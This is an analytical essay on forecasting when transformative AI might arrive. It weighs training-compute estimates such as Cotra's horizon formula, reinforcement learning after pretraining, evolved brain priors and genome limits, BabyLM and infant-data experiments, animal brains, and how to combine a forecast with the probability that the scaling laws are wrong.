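required experience = H × K × P

P is the number of parameters, and K is the number of training samples needed per parameter. H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed per sample to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra measures H in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second.

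For next-token prediction, the horizon is a single token, or about a quarter of a second of reading, because the text immediately shows whether the prediction was good. If the task is to run a company, it may take months to find out whether a change in strategy helped.

The table applies the formula to a network with 10^14 parameters. With K set to 20, the ratio from Chinchilla, the formula gives 2 × 10^15 samples. The compute column is based on an assumed four tokens per second and six FLOP per parameter per token.

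| Horizon length | Experience in seconds | Experience in years | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 2 × 10^15 | 63 million | 5 × 10^30 |
| One hour | 7 × 10^18 | 230 billion | 2 × 10^34 |
| One year | 6 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^38 |

Developers could shorten the calendar time by running many copies at once and faster than human speed, but they would still have to pay for all the compute. Going from a second to a year multiplies the cost by 32 million, more than any plausible error in the synapse count would.

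Cotra treated the horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. According to Epoch AI's summary, she put 15% of her weight on horizons of one to 1,000 seconds, 30% on horizons of 1,000 to a million seconds (about 12 days), and 20% on horizons of a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). The rest went to other anchors and to the possibility that all of them were too low. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model of AI progress and Epoch AI's later GATE model used her method to set the compute requirement.

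Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed about whether the horizon is a property of the training run or of the task. Kokotajlo took the first view, defining the horizon as the average amount of experience per sample. He pointed out that the brain updates constantly, perhaps every second or so, and still learns to carry out long plans. Shah took the second view. He argued that a model for summarising documents should need less training than one that works as a personal assistant, and that only the horizon can represent that difference in Cotra's formula.

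But they agreed that a developer could avoid needing so much training by doing almost all of it on next-token prediction, which has a very short horizon, and then fine-tuning the model briefly on the long task. Suppose the network above trains on 2 × 10^15 one-second samples and then makes a million attempts at a task that lasts a year. The attempts add 3 × 10^13 seconds of experience, or 1.6% of the total. The formula for a one-year horizon would have required 32 million times as much experience as the first stage.

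Nobody knows whether a thousand attempts, or a million, would be enough for a task as hard as running a research programme. The reply works only if the model has already learned, in pretraining, most of what the task requires. Shah found it persuasive enough to put all his weight on short horizons. Along with some other changes, this moved his median for TAI about ten years earlier, to 2041. Kokotajlo tried the same weighting in his version of Cotra's model and got 2031.

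*Fermi estimate of future training runs* gives another reason to expect skill over short horizons to extend to longer ones. It suggests that what the brain does in one second may be a complete step of thought, and that a model could reason or plan for much longer by repeating such steps on its earlier results. It estimates that 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters should be enough to match the brain on any one-second task. The feedback could still arrive much later, so judging a year's work remains a problem.

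The performance of current models seems to support the shorter horizons. They complete some software tasks that take skilled people hours, although no developer has come near 10^34 FLOP. This is only partial evidence, because a long programming task can give frequent feedback, such as whether the code runs. A task's length can therefore be very different from its horizon in Cotra's sense. The "time horizon" measured by the research organisation METR also differs from Cotra's horizon, so it cannot be put into the formula as H. METR (2026) defines it by the amount of human labour a task takes and warns that it is not how long an AI can work independently.

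### More ability at the same pretraining loss

All three methods largely treat a model's ability as fixed after pretraining, the stage when it learns to predict text. But developers now do much more to a model after that stage.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer. The training software scores each attempt and adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. This raises the chance that the model will use what it knows to solve the problem, though its predictions of ordinary web text may not improve and may even get slightly worse.

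DeepSeek published an unusually clear example in January 2025. It made a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, without first showing it worked solutions. During this training, the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The number of parameters and the pretraining data did not change, so a forecast based on pretraining loss would have predicted the same ability before and after.

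Longer reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its parameters. A model that has to answer immediately can do only a fixed amount of computation per token. If it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each result in the next step, notice mistakes and try another method. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned during training to write longer solutions to hard problems. A model can also make several attempts at a question. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts per question raised R1-Zero's score from 71.0% to 86.7%.

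Small improvements in reliability matter most for long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot correct its errors, has a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. If a second model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 37%. The two models might have almost the same average loss on web text.

Researchers disagree about how much new ability reinforcement learning creates. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models trained this way solved more problems than the original pretrained models when both had only a few attempts at each, but that the pretrained models solved as many or more when given hundreds. This suggests that the training they examined mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Greater reliability may be enough for a forecast of economic effects, because an employer needs work that is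 usually right and often has no easy way to pick a good answer out of hundreds.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. METR reported in January that its measured time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. Better pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software around the models all contributed to that growth. Developers rarely publish their models' losses, so we can't say how much of the growth happened at a fixed loss.

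### A range of losses

Models with the same loss can have very different abilities, so a forecaster should give a range of losses and the probability that each would be low enough for a particular task. The forecast should specify the text used to measure the loss, the training that follows pretraining and the amount of reasoning allowed per task, because without those details it cannot be checked against later models.

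This example uses Epoch AI's inputs and varies only the slowdown factor. The model's task is to write a 5,600-token paper that an expert cannot tell from a human scientist's, with no training after pretraining. The compute figures use Hoffmann's printed constants.

| Loss above the floor | Probability that it is low enough | Compute-optimal training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 15% | 3 × 10^26 |
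| 0.017 | 50% | 2 × 10^31 |
| 0.003 | 85% | 10^36 |

The range in compute is very wide because loss falls slowly near the floor. On the same assumptions, a brain-sized network trained on 20 tokens per parameter has a 37% chance of being good enough with the printed constants and 58% with the refit. If it is trained on only a lifetime of words, its chance is below 1%. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning should raise all these probabilities, since they let a model do more at a given loss, but nobody has measured by how much for a task like this. The probabilities also cover only producing the paper, so a forecast of TAI requires a separate estimate of whether a model that can produce the paper can also do the research.

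## Allowing for what evolution built into the brain

According to Hoffmann's formula, a brain-sized network trained on about as many words as a person hears and reads in a lifetime would predict text less well than GPT-3 did in 2020. Yet some people run companies or do original research. People may learn by a better method than the one the formula describes, or they may start with something the network lacks. The usual candidate for that something is evolved priors, meaning the structure, instincts and learning biases that the genome gives the brain before any experience.

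A good prior can replace a lot of data. Suppose a network receives a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and has to mark the edges in it on a grid of the same size. If every point on the grid can depend on every pixel, the network has 100 million numbers to learn, and it has to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture. An engineer can instead build in the one-sentence assumption that edges look the same everywhere and depend only on nearby pixels. The network then applies one filter of 5 by 5 numbers across the whole picture, a design called a convolution, and has 25 numbers to learn.

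### Three explanations

Shah argues that evolution can build prior knowledge into a brain, but engineers will find it hard to do the same for an artificial network, so the network has to learn that knowledge from extra data. He offers this as a simple model of why networks need so much data, and relies mainly on the scaling laws themselves. On his view, the laws already include the extra data needed to make up for missing priors, so a forecaster should not adjust their data requirements.

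Kokotajlo thinks we can learn little from the brain's design about what an AI needs. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he imagines that a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, would be enough for TAI. He argues that the brain would look just as intricate in that world as it does in ours. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow the animal down and make birth more dangerous, so natural selection would favour clever modules that achieved the same ability with less tissue. Instincts would spread because they shorten a risky childhood, even if slow learning would have worked too. Selection tests millions of individuals over millions of generations anyway, so finding these refinements requires no extra search.

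He adds that perhaps most of the brain's inherited complexity exists to direct its abilities toward reproduction rather than to increase them, and an AI could do without that part. An animal with a very capable brain but no instincts would be unfit, because it would have no particular tendency to reproduce.

This is a good argument against inferring a network's requirements from the brain, but it is not evidence that the simple network would work, since the factor of ten is only a supposition. It also partly supports Shah. If instincts save an animal brain tissue and years of childhood, a network without them needs more parameters and more data, and we don't yet know how much more of each. In the comments, Kokotajlo suggested that people may also get by on little data because they are good at picking out the experiences worth learning from.

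Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, thinks the missing ingredient is a learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the human cortex as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He has proposed elsewhere that over 90% of the brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning that it produces useless signals at first and becomes useful only through learning. This includes the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. The main exceptions, in his account, are the brainstem and the hypothalamus. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that these mostly hardwired parts set the goals and reward signals that shape what the rest learns.

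Byrnes illustrates the division with a made-up bird that can recognise a good song from birth but does not know how to sing one. It would learn to sing by trial and error, using its inborn judgement to tell which attempts were good. People would rightly call the song instinctive, although no gene contained instructions for singing it.

Byrnes does not think the brain starts as a blank slate. The genome could set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the timing of development, just as an engineer chooses a convolutional architecture before training its weights from random values. So Byrnes and Shah can agree that evolution supplied useful biases. They differ on whether engineers must make up for the lack of those biases with more data or could write a better algorithm. Byrnes expects such an algorithm to need far less compute.

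Some of Byrnes's evidence comes from newborns. The developmental scientists Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's eye, face, head and limb movements at birth but gradually takes over during the first year and beyond. Byrnes also points to the similarity of circuits across the cortex. Ohmae and Ohmae (2024) write that the neocortex and the cerebellum each have a uniform circuit structure but serve sensory, cognitive and motor functions. If one circuit design can handle both vision and language, the regions responsible for them probably differ because of what each has learned. Similarly, AI developers use a single type of network for text, images and robot control.

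A reader with a background in neuroscience objected that cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never opened their eyes. Byrnes asked whether those cells had learned from retinal waves, bursts of activity that cross the retina before an animal can see. Blocking the waves badly disrupts the visual cortex, which is consistent with that explanation. If the cells did learn this way, evolution supplied practice data instead of finished connections, and whether to call the result learning or a prior is partly a matter of definition. Byrnes says his strongest reason for confidence is that he has explained many facts about the brain on this assumption without getting stuck, which is hard for anyone else to check.

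### The flight analogy

Kokotajlo's positive evidence for Shorty comes from the history of flight. He imagines the same two speakers in the late 1800s. Shorty says birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, and that people will be able to build flying machines soon after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody understands how birds soar without flapping or how they steer. Longs adds that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so inventors might have to go through generations of crashed machines.

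Kokotajlo picked power-to-weight ratio as the key variable before looking at any data. The engine in the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft turned out to be close to bird muscle on this measure, producing about 12 horsepower and weighing about 80 kilograms, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures for earlier and later engines, which showed that the ratio rose over time and reached that of bird muscle at about the time people first flew. Kokotajlo concludes that progress in engines determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, although insight and experiment determined who invented it.

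The data are rough. For many steam engines, Nanjajjar could find only the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo also estimates that human muscle is about ten times weaker for its weight than bird muscle, so the first aircraft engines may have been the first engines that were much better than a pedalling pilot. That may have been the threshold inventors needed to pass, and the match to birds may be a coincidence.

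Samuel Langley's 1903 aircraft is another test of the analogy. Its engine produced 52 horsepower and weighed less than 100 kilograms, which made it nearly four times as powerful for its weight as the Wrights' engine. The aircraft crashed on launch in October and again in December, nine days before the Wrights flew. The better engine did not make up for the worse design, but two teams were ready to try within days of each other, which supports Kokotajlo's claim about timing.

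One reader offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. A fusion version of Shorty would say that the key variables are temperature, pressure and control of the plasma, that the tokamak (a ring-shaped magnetic chamber) is good enough in principle, and that stronger magnets would solve any remaining problems. Researchers had heated plasma well beyond the temperature of the sun's core by the late 1970s, but no fusion plant yet supplies a power grid. The sun holds its plasma together by gravity, which engineers can't copy, so matching its temperature was easier than confining the plasma. Someone who chose temperature as the key variable would have predicted fusion power about half a century too early.

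The two cases look equally reasonable in advance, and we know which variable mattered only in hindsight. Another reader pointed out that flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once, which may mean that flight is the easier problem. Kokotajlo himself would like to see a survey of many inventions with natural counterparts. Until someone does one, the analogy deserves little weight.

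Kokotajlo's own example of how brute force simplifies design was also mistaken. He wrote that with engines 100 times more powerful, anyone could fly a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor at each tip. A reader told him that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft. He later said the mistake made him take more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

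The more useful part of his essay is a test for the common argument that TAI is far away because brains have some property that machines lack. Kokotajlo says people who argue this need to show that TAI requires the property, and also that researchers will not find it fairly quickly once networks have reached the brain's size and training time. In the case of flight, soaring fails the test because aeroplanes never needed it, and steering fails because inventors solved it quickly, even though it was necessary.

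Kokotajlo tries the test on learning from little data and finds a respectable case that this ability is both necessary and hard to achieve. Managing a corporation or designing a new chip offers few examples to learn from, so a slow learner would make expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it acquired them. Researchers have also tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people, and the measured trends suggest that larger networks will still fall short. Kokotajlo is not persuaded, partly because he has not checked these claims. He also suspects that somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flight control would take decades.

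Part of that case weakened within a year. EfficientZero, a game-playing program that researchers published in 2021, had about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, its median score across the games was 109%. The program had about as much practice as the tester, and it had no evolved priors. But Atari games are very different from managing a corporation, and a person playing one for the first time already knows what a ladder or a key is for.

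### What fits in the genome

The genome limits how much information evolution can have built into the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, and each holds two bits because it can be one of four letters. That makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A brain with 10^14 synapses has about 17,000 synapses for every bit of the genome.

In 2019, Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, compared the capacity of the human genome with the information needed to describe the brain's wiring. Specifying which of about 10^11 neurons a synapse connects to takes 37 bits, so a full list for 10^14 synapses would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's capacity. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so 9 bits per synapse are enough. A list for its 7,000 or so synapses would take about 8 kilobytes, which fits easily in its 25-megabyte genome. The wiring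 is nearly the same from one worm to the next.

In larger animals, therefore, the genome can contain only rules for growing a brain. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt* from a 2026 book, Brette writes that the genome specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops, but does not encode the strengths of synapses or contain a map of the brain, even at the level of whole areas.

Such rules can still determine which types of neuron grow where, which regions connect, how synapses change with use, and which tastes or sensations act as rewards, but they cannot contain a vocabulary or a set of facts. As Byrnes points out, the genome cannot attach a reward to a concept such as "having many descendants", because it cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent that concept, if any do.

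In 2024, Zador and colleagues tested how much ability wiring rules can encode. They used a small network as an artificial genome. It took labels for two neurons and produced the strength of their connection, so running it on every pair generated a much larger network. The small network could be several powers of ten more compact than the one it generated. Without any training of its own, the generated network sometimes worked almost as well as one trained in the usual way. For harder tasks, the generated networks were also better at learning new, related tasks. But the researchers had to train the artificial genome first. The experiment shows that a compact code can hold real ability, but leaves open how much training it takes to find one.

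Zador and Byrnes draw different conclusions from the same arithmetic. Because many animals do impressive things soon after birth, Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from inherited wiring rules and owes little to clever learning. Byrnes argues that whatever makes people intelligent must be simple enough to fit in the genome alongside the instructions for the rest of the body. Zador's argument is strongest for behaviour such as a foal's first steps and weaker for chemistry or software engineering, which our ancestors never practised.

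The limit does rule out one version of Shah's position, that evolution gave people a store of knowledge anywhere near as large as what a language model learns from text. At 16 bits per parameter, 750 megabytes would hold a model with 375 million parameters, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Most of the genome also seems to have no function that depends on its exact sequence, and much of the rest builds organs other than the brain.

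The genetic difference between people and chimpanzees is even smaller. The two genomes differ at about 35 million single letters. Recording the position and new letter of each difference takes about ten bits, so the full list takes about 44 megabytes, not counting longer insertions and deletions. Only about half of those changes occurred in the human lineage, and most of them probably do nothing.

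The cell and womb that DNA needs may carry information in addition to what is in the DNA. But very premature babies often develop normally, so the last 10 to 15 weeks in the womb can't supply much that is essential.

The other version of Shah's position could still be right, because a short rule can vastly reduce the data needed, as convolution does. A short code can also be hard to find. Byrnes himself compares the brain's algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof may turn out to be elegant once someone finds it.

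### The cost of finding the priors

Cotra's report includes an estimate for the worst case, in which engineers have to repeat evolution's whole search. This is her evolution anchor:

1. Animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 nematodes (small worms) are alive at any time. At 10^4 FLOP per second each, they perform 10^25 FLOP per second.
3. Multiplying the two gives 10^41 FLOP.

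Today's 7 billion or more people, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform almost as much computation as all the nematodes, but there were no people for most of evolutionary history. The total computation over evolutionary history is about 200 trillion times the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%.

Many readers treat 10^41 as a ceiling, reasoning that since evolution produced human intelligence, the same amount of computation should be enough to do it again. Sempere objects that the figure includes only the computation done by neurons. A simulation would also have to compute the environment in which animals evolved, including weather, food and other animals.

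Kokotajlo replied with a rough calculation. Adding 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second to simulate the environment would hardly change the total. Spread over the earth's surface, that allows about 10^12 FLOP per second per 10-by-10-metre square, comparable to a good graphics card. He thought this would probably be enough for a detailed simulation. But if every nematode needed its own detailed surroundings, the total would rise by a factor of about 10^7, to 10^48 FLOP. The estimate therefore depends on how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence, which nobody knows.

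The ceiling could also be too low because evolution may have been lucky. We could only find ourselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, so we can't infer from our history how often it fails. If one planet in a thousand gets as far as human intelligence, engineers should expect to need about a thousand attempts.

The estimate of 10^41 FLOP may also be far too high. Population sizes depended on how much food there was, and an animal's survival is a very noisy test of its brain. Engineers could use smaller populations and clearer tests, and start from something more capable than a worm. Suppose the important changes came after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, perhaps 7 million years ago, and about 100,000 individuals were alive at a time, which is a guess. Their brains would then have performed around 2 × 10^34 FLOP in total, about seven powers of ten less.

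In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope gives another reason to expect that a search could use less compute than evolution did. Assuming only two updates a second, a brain adjusts itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while selection slightly shifts the population's mix of genes. Nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP therefore went into animals living their lives, with very little change to the design after each life. An engineer who could judge a design from a short trial would avoid most of that computation.

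Byrnes makes a similar point about what Cotra calls the genome anchor, which treats the bytes of the genome as the parameters that training has to set and a lifetime as one training example. He thinks the genome corresponds instead to the settings an engineer chooses before training, such as the type of network and the size of each update, and a lifetime corresponds to a complete training run. Developers usually choose those settings from small experiments and train their largest model once. Byrnes guesses that 10 to 100 lifetime-long runs would be enough to get the settings right, though he says he isn't basing the number on anything in particular.

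The table shows how much the treatment of priors matters. It uses Carlsmith's central figure of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of brain activity.

| Assumption about priors | Calculation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the kind of algorithm and need 10 to 100 lifetime-long runs to tune it | 10 to 100 × 10^24 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| A simple network ten times the brain's size, trained ten times as long, is enough | 10 × 10 × 10^24 | 10^26 |
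| Extra data makes up for the missing priors | 10^14 parameters at 20 tokens each | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| Engineers repeat the evolution that followed the split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10^14 seconds × 10^20 FLOP per second | 2 × 10^34 |
| Engineers repeat the evolution of all animals | 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second | 10^41 |

The first two amounts are smaller than the estimate for Grok 4. If either assumption is right, developers have had enough compute for some time and lack only the algorithm. The falling price of compute would then be the wrong basis for a forecast, because the date would depend on when somebody discovers the algorithm.

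### Models trained on a child's data

Researchers can test the value of evolved priors by training an ordinary network on the data that a young animal or child receives. If the network learns the same skill as the animal or child, that skill does not require priors beyond those in the network's design.

The largest test of this kind is the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes its two main tracks. In one, competitors train a language model on fewer than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 12. In the other, they use fewer than 10 million, about as many as a child hears in a little over a year. The text includes film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles as well as speech to children, so it only roughly matches what a child hears.

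BLiMP, one of the main tests, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a small point of grammar, such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Across the competition's tests, the winning models in the 2023 round outscored models trained on trillions of words. The winners used a modified version of an existing type of network that learns by filling in hidden words. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy text first, and most gained little or nothing.

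In the second round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the compute a team used and its score. This matters for the brain-sized network because it suggests that compute can partly substitute for data even at this scale. Models trained on pictures as well as text did not beat the organisers' baselines, so adding pictures has not yet given these models the advantage LeCun would expect.

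Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report on the third round in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* and describe it as an attempt to close the gap in data efficiency between people and machines. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) explains that the standard tracks allow ten passes over the text but do not limit FLOP. A model on the larger track can therefore process a billion words, counting repeats. The 2025 winner on standard language tasks in the 10-million-word track was another model that fills in hidden words, and it changed which words to hide as training went on. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced the fourth round in February in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. It keeps both word limits and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

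These results suggest that a learner can pick up most of English grammar from as many words as a child encounters, without an inborn grammar. They provide much less evidence about the abilities that would make an AI transformative. A 12-year-old can also plan a trip, explain a joke and learn a card game from a single demonstration, and no BabyLM model comes close to that.

Experiments with video lead to a similar conclusion. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking life over that period. The model, which had no built-in idea of what an object is, learned to match 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. When the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures, it picked the right one about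 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most two-year-olds would do better on such familiar words, but they have had about 100 times as much experience.

The best evidence here for Shorty's view that a larger network needs less experience comes from two estimates by Emin Orhan. In 2021, he estimated that networks would need a million to a billion years of human-like video to recognise objects as well as people do. In 2023, he repeated the exercise, but increased the size of the networks and images as well as the amount of data. He now estimated that a model with 2.5 billion parameters would need 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years, though the largest model he trained had 633 million parameters and 5,000 hours of video. The estimate fell by a factor of at least 400,000 without any change to the networks' built-in knowledge. The earlier gap, which had seemed to be strong evidence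 for evolved priors, came largely from holding the size of the network fixed.

The cleanest comparison uses newborn chicks, because experimenters can control everything the chicks see. Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood at Indiana University reported one in 2023. Each chick spent its first days in a chamber where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning through a limited range of angles, and the chick became attached to it. The experimenters later showed this object from new angles beside an unfamiliar one. The chicks tended to stay near the familiar object, so they could recognise it from views they had never seen.

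The researchers then built the same chamber in a video-game engine, recorded what a chick would see as it moved around, and trained transformers on the images. This training used no labels, and the networks learned by treating views close together in time as related. Given the same amount of data as the chicks, they solved the same recognition task, so a general-purpose network needed no more data than a newborn animal. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the researchers used a small classifier trained on labelled images to get its answers. The chick also needed an instinct to approach the first object it saw, which is the kind of inborn steering that Byrnes describes.

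For grammar, naming and object recognition, evolved knowledge seems to explain less of the gap than people once assumed. Nobody has run an equally controlled test of reasoning or long-term planning, and doing so would be hard because no experimenter can raise a person on a known set of inputs.

### Elephants and whales

Other large-brained animals give a rough test of whether size and training time are enough. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, according to a 2014 count by Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues. But 251 billion are in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, about a third as many as in the human cortex. Herculano-Houzel takes this as evidence that the neurons in the cortex are the ones that matter for intelligence.

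That explanation fits less well if synapses are the counterpart of parameters. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of the human cortex, so if synapses are about as densely packed in both, the elephant's has roughly twice as many. That would make the elephant's network larger than a person's by the measure this estimate uses, but it remains only a possibility because no one seems to have counted the elephant's synapses.

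Whales are harder to explain by neuron counts. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues reported in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex. They sampled thin slices of tissue, and the same method gives 19 to 23 billion for people, so the whale has over one and a half times as many by this count. The whale figure is disputed, and Herculano-Houzel expects a much lower one based on the pattern in related land mammals.

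Elephants and pilot whales may match or exceed humans in brain size and, since both can live for more than 50 years, in lifetime training. They also have evolved priors. They are clever and social, but neither does anything like science. If the counts are right, a brain-sized network with decades of experience is not enough for human abilities, even when evolution has given it a working learning algorithm.

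Shorty could answer that these animals lack hands and live where tools are of little use, so their abilities went into other things. Human history suggests a further answer. People with brains as large as ours have existed for about 300,000 years, but for nearly all of that time they had no writing, cities or science. Pope emphasises that human culture passes part of what one generation learns to the next, which gives each new brain better training data. A child today can learn arithmetic in a few years because other people took thousands of years to work it out. Language models get this accumulated knowledge from their training text. A network that had to learn from one lifetime of raw experience, without a teacher, would be in the same position as the whale.

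## Giving a probability to the scaling laws being wrong

The scaling-law case against Shorty's network being transformative assumes that Hoffmann's formula applies to a network thousands of times larger than any used to fit it. A forecaster therefore also needs to estimate the probability that the formula does not apply, and the probability that the network would be transformative in that case.

### Combining an estimate with the chance of error

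Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to combine such numbers. Their subject is catastrophes that scientists consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider endangering humanity. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this is only the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Arguments that look watertight often have hidden flaws, so a reader has to add the case in which this one fails:

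P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the event, A means the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". In the example, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Multiplying these gives one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Allowing for a chance of error raises the estimate here because almost any other probability is higher than one in a billion. It would lower an estimate very close to 100% for the same reason. A small chance of error hardly changes a moderate estimate, and might turn 10% into 10.001%.

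Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For the brain-sized network, the theory is that loss falls predictably as networks get more parameters and data. The model is the formula for that loss, along with the choices about how to convert synapses into parameters and a lifetime into tokens. The calculations include fitting the constants and the arithmetic that follows. Each part has to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question, and the probability that the argument is sound is the product of the three parts' probabilities of being adequate. If the theory has a 95% chance of being adequate, the model 92% and the calculations 97%, the argument has about an 85% chance of being sound.

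Three per cent is not too much to allow for miscalculation. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A rounding error and a fault in the fitting software both affected Hoffmann's formula, and no one published a correction for two years.

### A worked case

X is the claim that a network with at least 10^14 parameters would be transformative if it were trained on one lifetime of experience, using methods that engineers have now or could work out within a few years. X is limited to these methods because Shorty claims that engineers could build such a network with them. If X allowed any learning algorithm, the human brain would be almost enough to show that X is true, since it is a network of that size that learns to do research in a few decades.

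Suppose the scaling laws have an 85% chance of applying to this network, and that if they do, it has a 2% chance of being transformative. If they do not apply, suppose the chance is 40%. Then:

P(X) = 0.02 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.017 + 0.060 = 0.077

The total is 7.7%, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the case where the laws fail. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that reporting the 2% alone would be misleading.

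The total also equals 2% plus 15% of the difference between 40% and 2%. The possibility that the scaling laws are wrong therefore affects the total only if the network is more or less likely to be transformative when they fail. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Low value | Total | High value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the laws do not apply | 15% | 5% | 3.9% | 30% | 13.4% |
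| Chance of TAI if they apply | 2% | 0.5% | 6.4% | 4% | 9.4% |
| Chance of TAI if they do not apply | 40% | 2% | 2.0% | 80% | 13.7% |

The chance of TAI if the laws fail is the input that matters most, because it has the widest plausible range, and it also has the least evidence behind it. Better measurements of the scaling constants would help little, because the total would still be 6% even if they reduced the 2% to zero.

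### Four ways for the laws to fail

One way to test the 40% is to ask what exactly might be wrong with the laws.

The fitted exponents are certainly off to some extent, but this matters only if the error is large enough to change the answer. It easily could be for a compute-optimal run with 10^14 parameters, since the printed constants and the refit give compute estimates that differ by a factor of about 40. For the lifetime run, the same two sets of constants give similar losses, 2.94 and 2.89. Nearly all the excess loss in that run comes from the data term, which does not require a long extrapolation because a lifetime's 10^9 tokens are a fifth of the smallest amount of data in Hoffmann's experiments.

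The curve could also bend outside the measured range, and the lifetime run is far outside it in one respect, with 100,000 parameters for every token. In both Hoffmann's and Kaplan's formulas, the amount of data limits how low the loss can go, however large the network is. If very large networks learned much more from each token, the true loss would be below that limit. But the curve could just as easily bend upwards, which would make the brain-sized network even less useful than the formula suggests. In Hoffmann's data, some of the runs with the least data for their size did much worse than other models with similar compute.

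Loss may also be the wrong measure of ability. The best evidence is that people predict text worse than a small version of GPT-2 but can still run companies. A network that learned from sight, touch and action might similarly have a poor loss on text but impressive abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable with little change in its loss, but it works on models of ordinary size too, so it is not a reason to build a brain-sized one. Conversely, loss could overstate the network's abilities if the network learned the statistics of its text without the skills behind them.

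Finally, the laws might hold for only one training recipe. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams measured one general type of network, trained to predict the next token with fairly standard settings. Kim's team showed that better settings help when data is scarce, but all their improvements combined helped only about as much as having five times the data. The brain-sized network would need 120 to 150 times the data to match GPT-3.

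*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) proposes a much more radical change of recipe. It starts from the standard distinction between variance, which is error from depending too much on the particular examples a learner happened to see, and bias, which is systematic error that more examples of the same kind would not remove. Gwern suggests that language models keep variance low, whereas brains keep bias low by having far more synapses than their data seem to justify.

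To imitate this, engineers would train an extremely large network on a small, diverse and heavily filtered dataset. They would use a very high learning rate, so each update would change the parameters a lot, and they would raise and lower the rate in cycles. Gwern expects the large updates to "catapult" the network out of parameter values that merely fit the training data and into values that capture the general rule.

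Two known effects make this more plausible. In double descent, performance on new data gets worse as a network approaches the minimum size needed to memorise its training data, then improves again as the network grows further. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples but starts getting new ones right only after much more training. Researchers first reported grokking in small networks learning simple arithmetic rules, a much simpler task than running a company.

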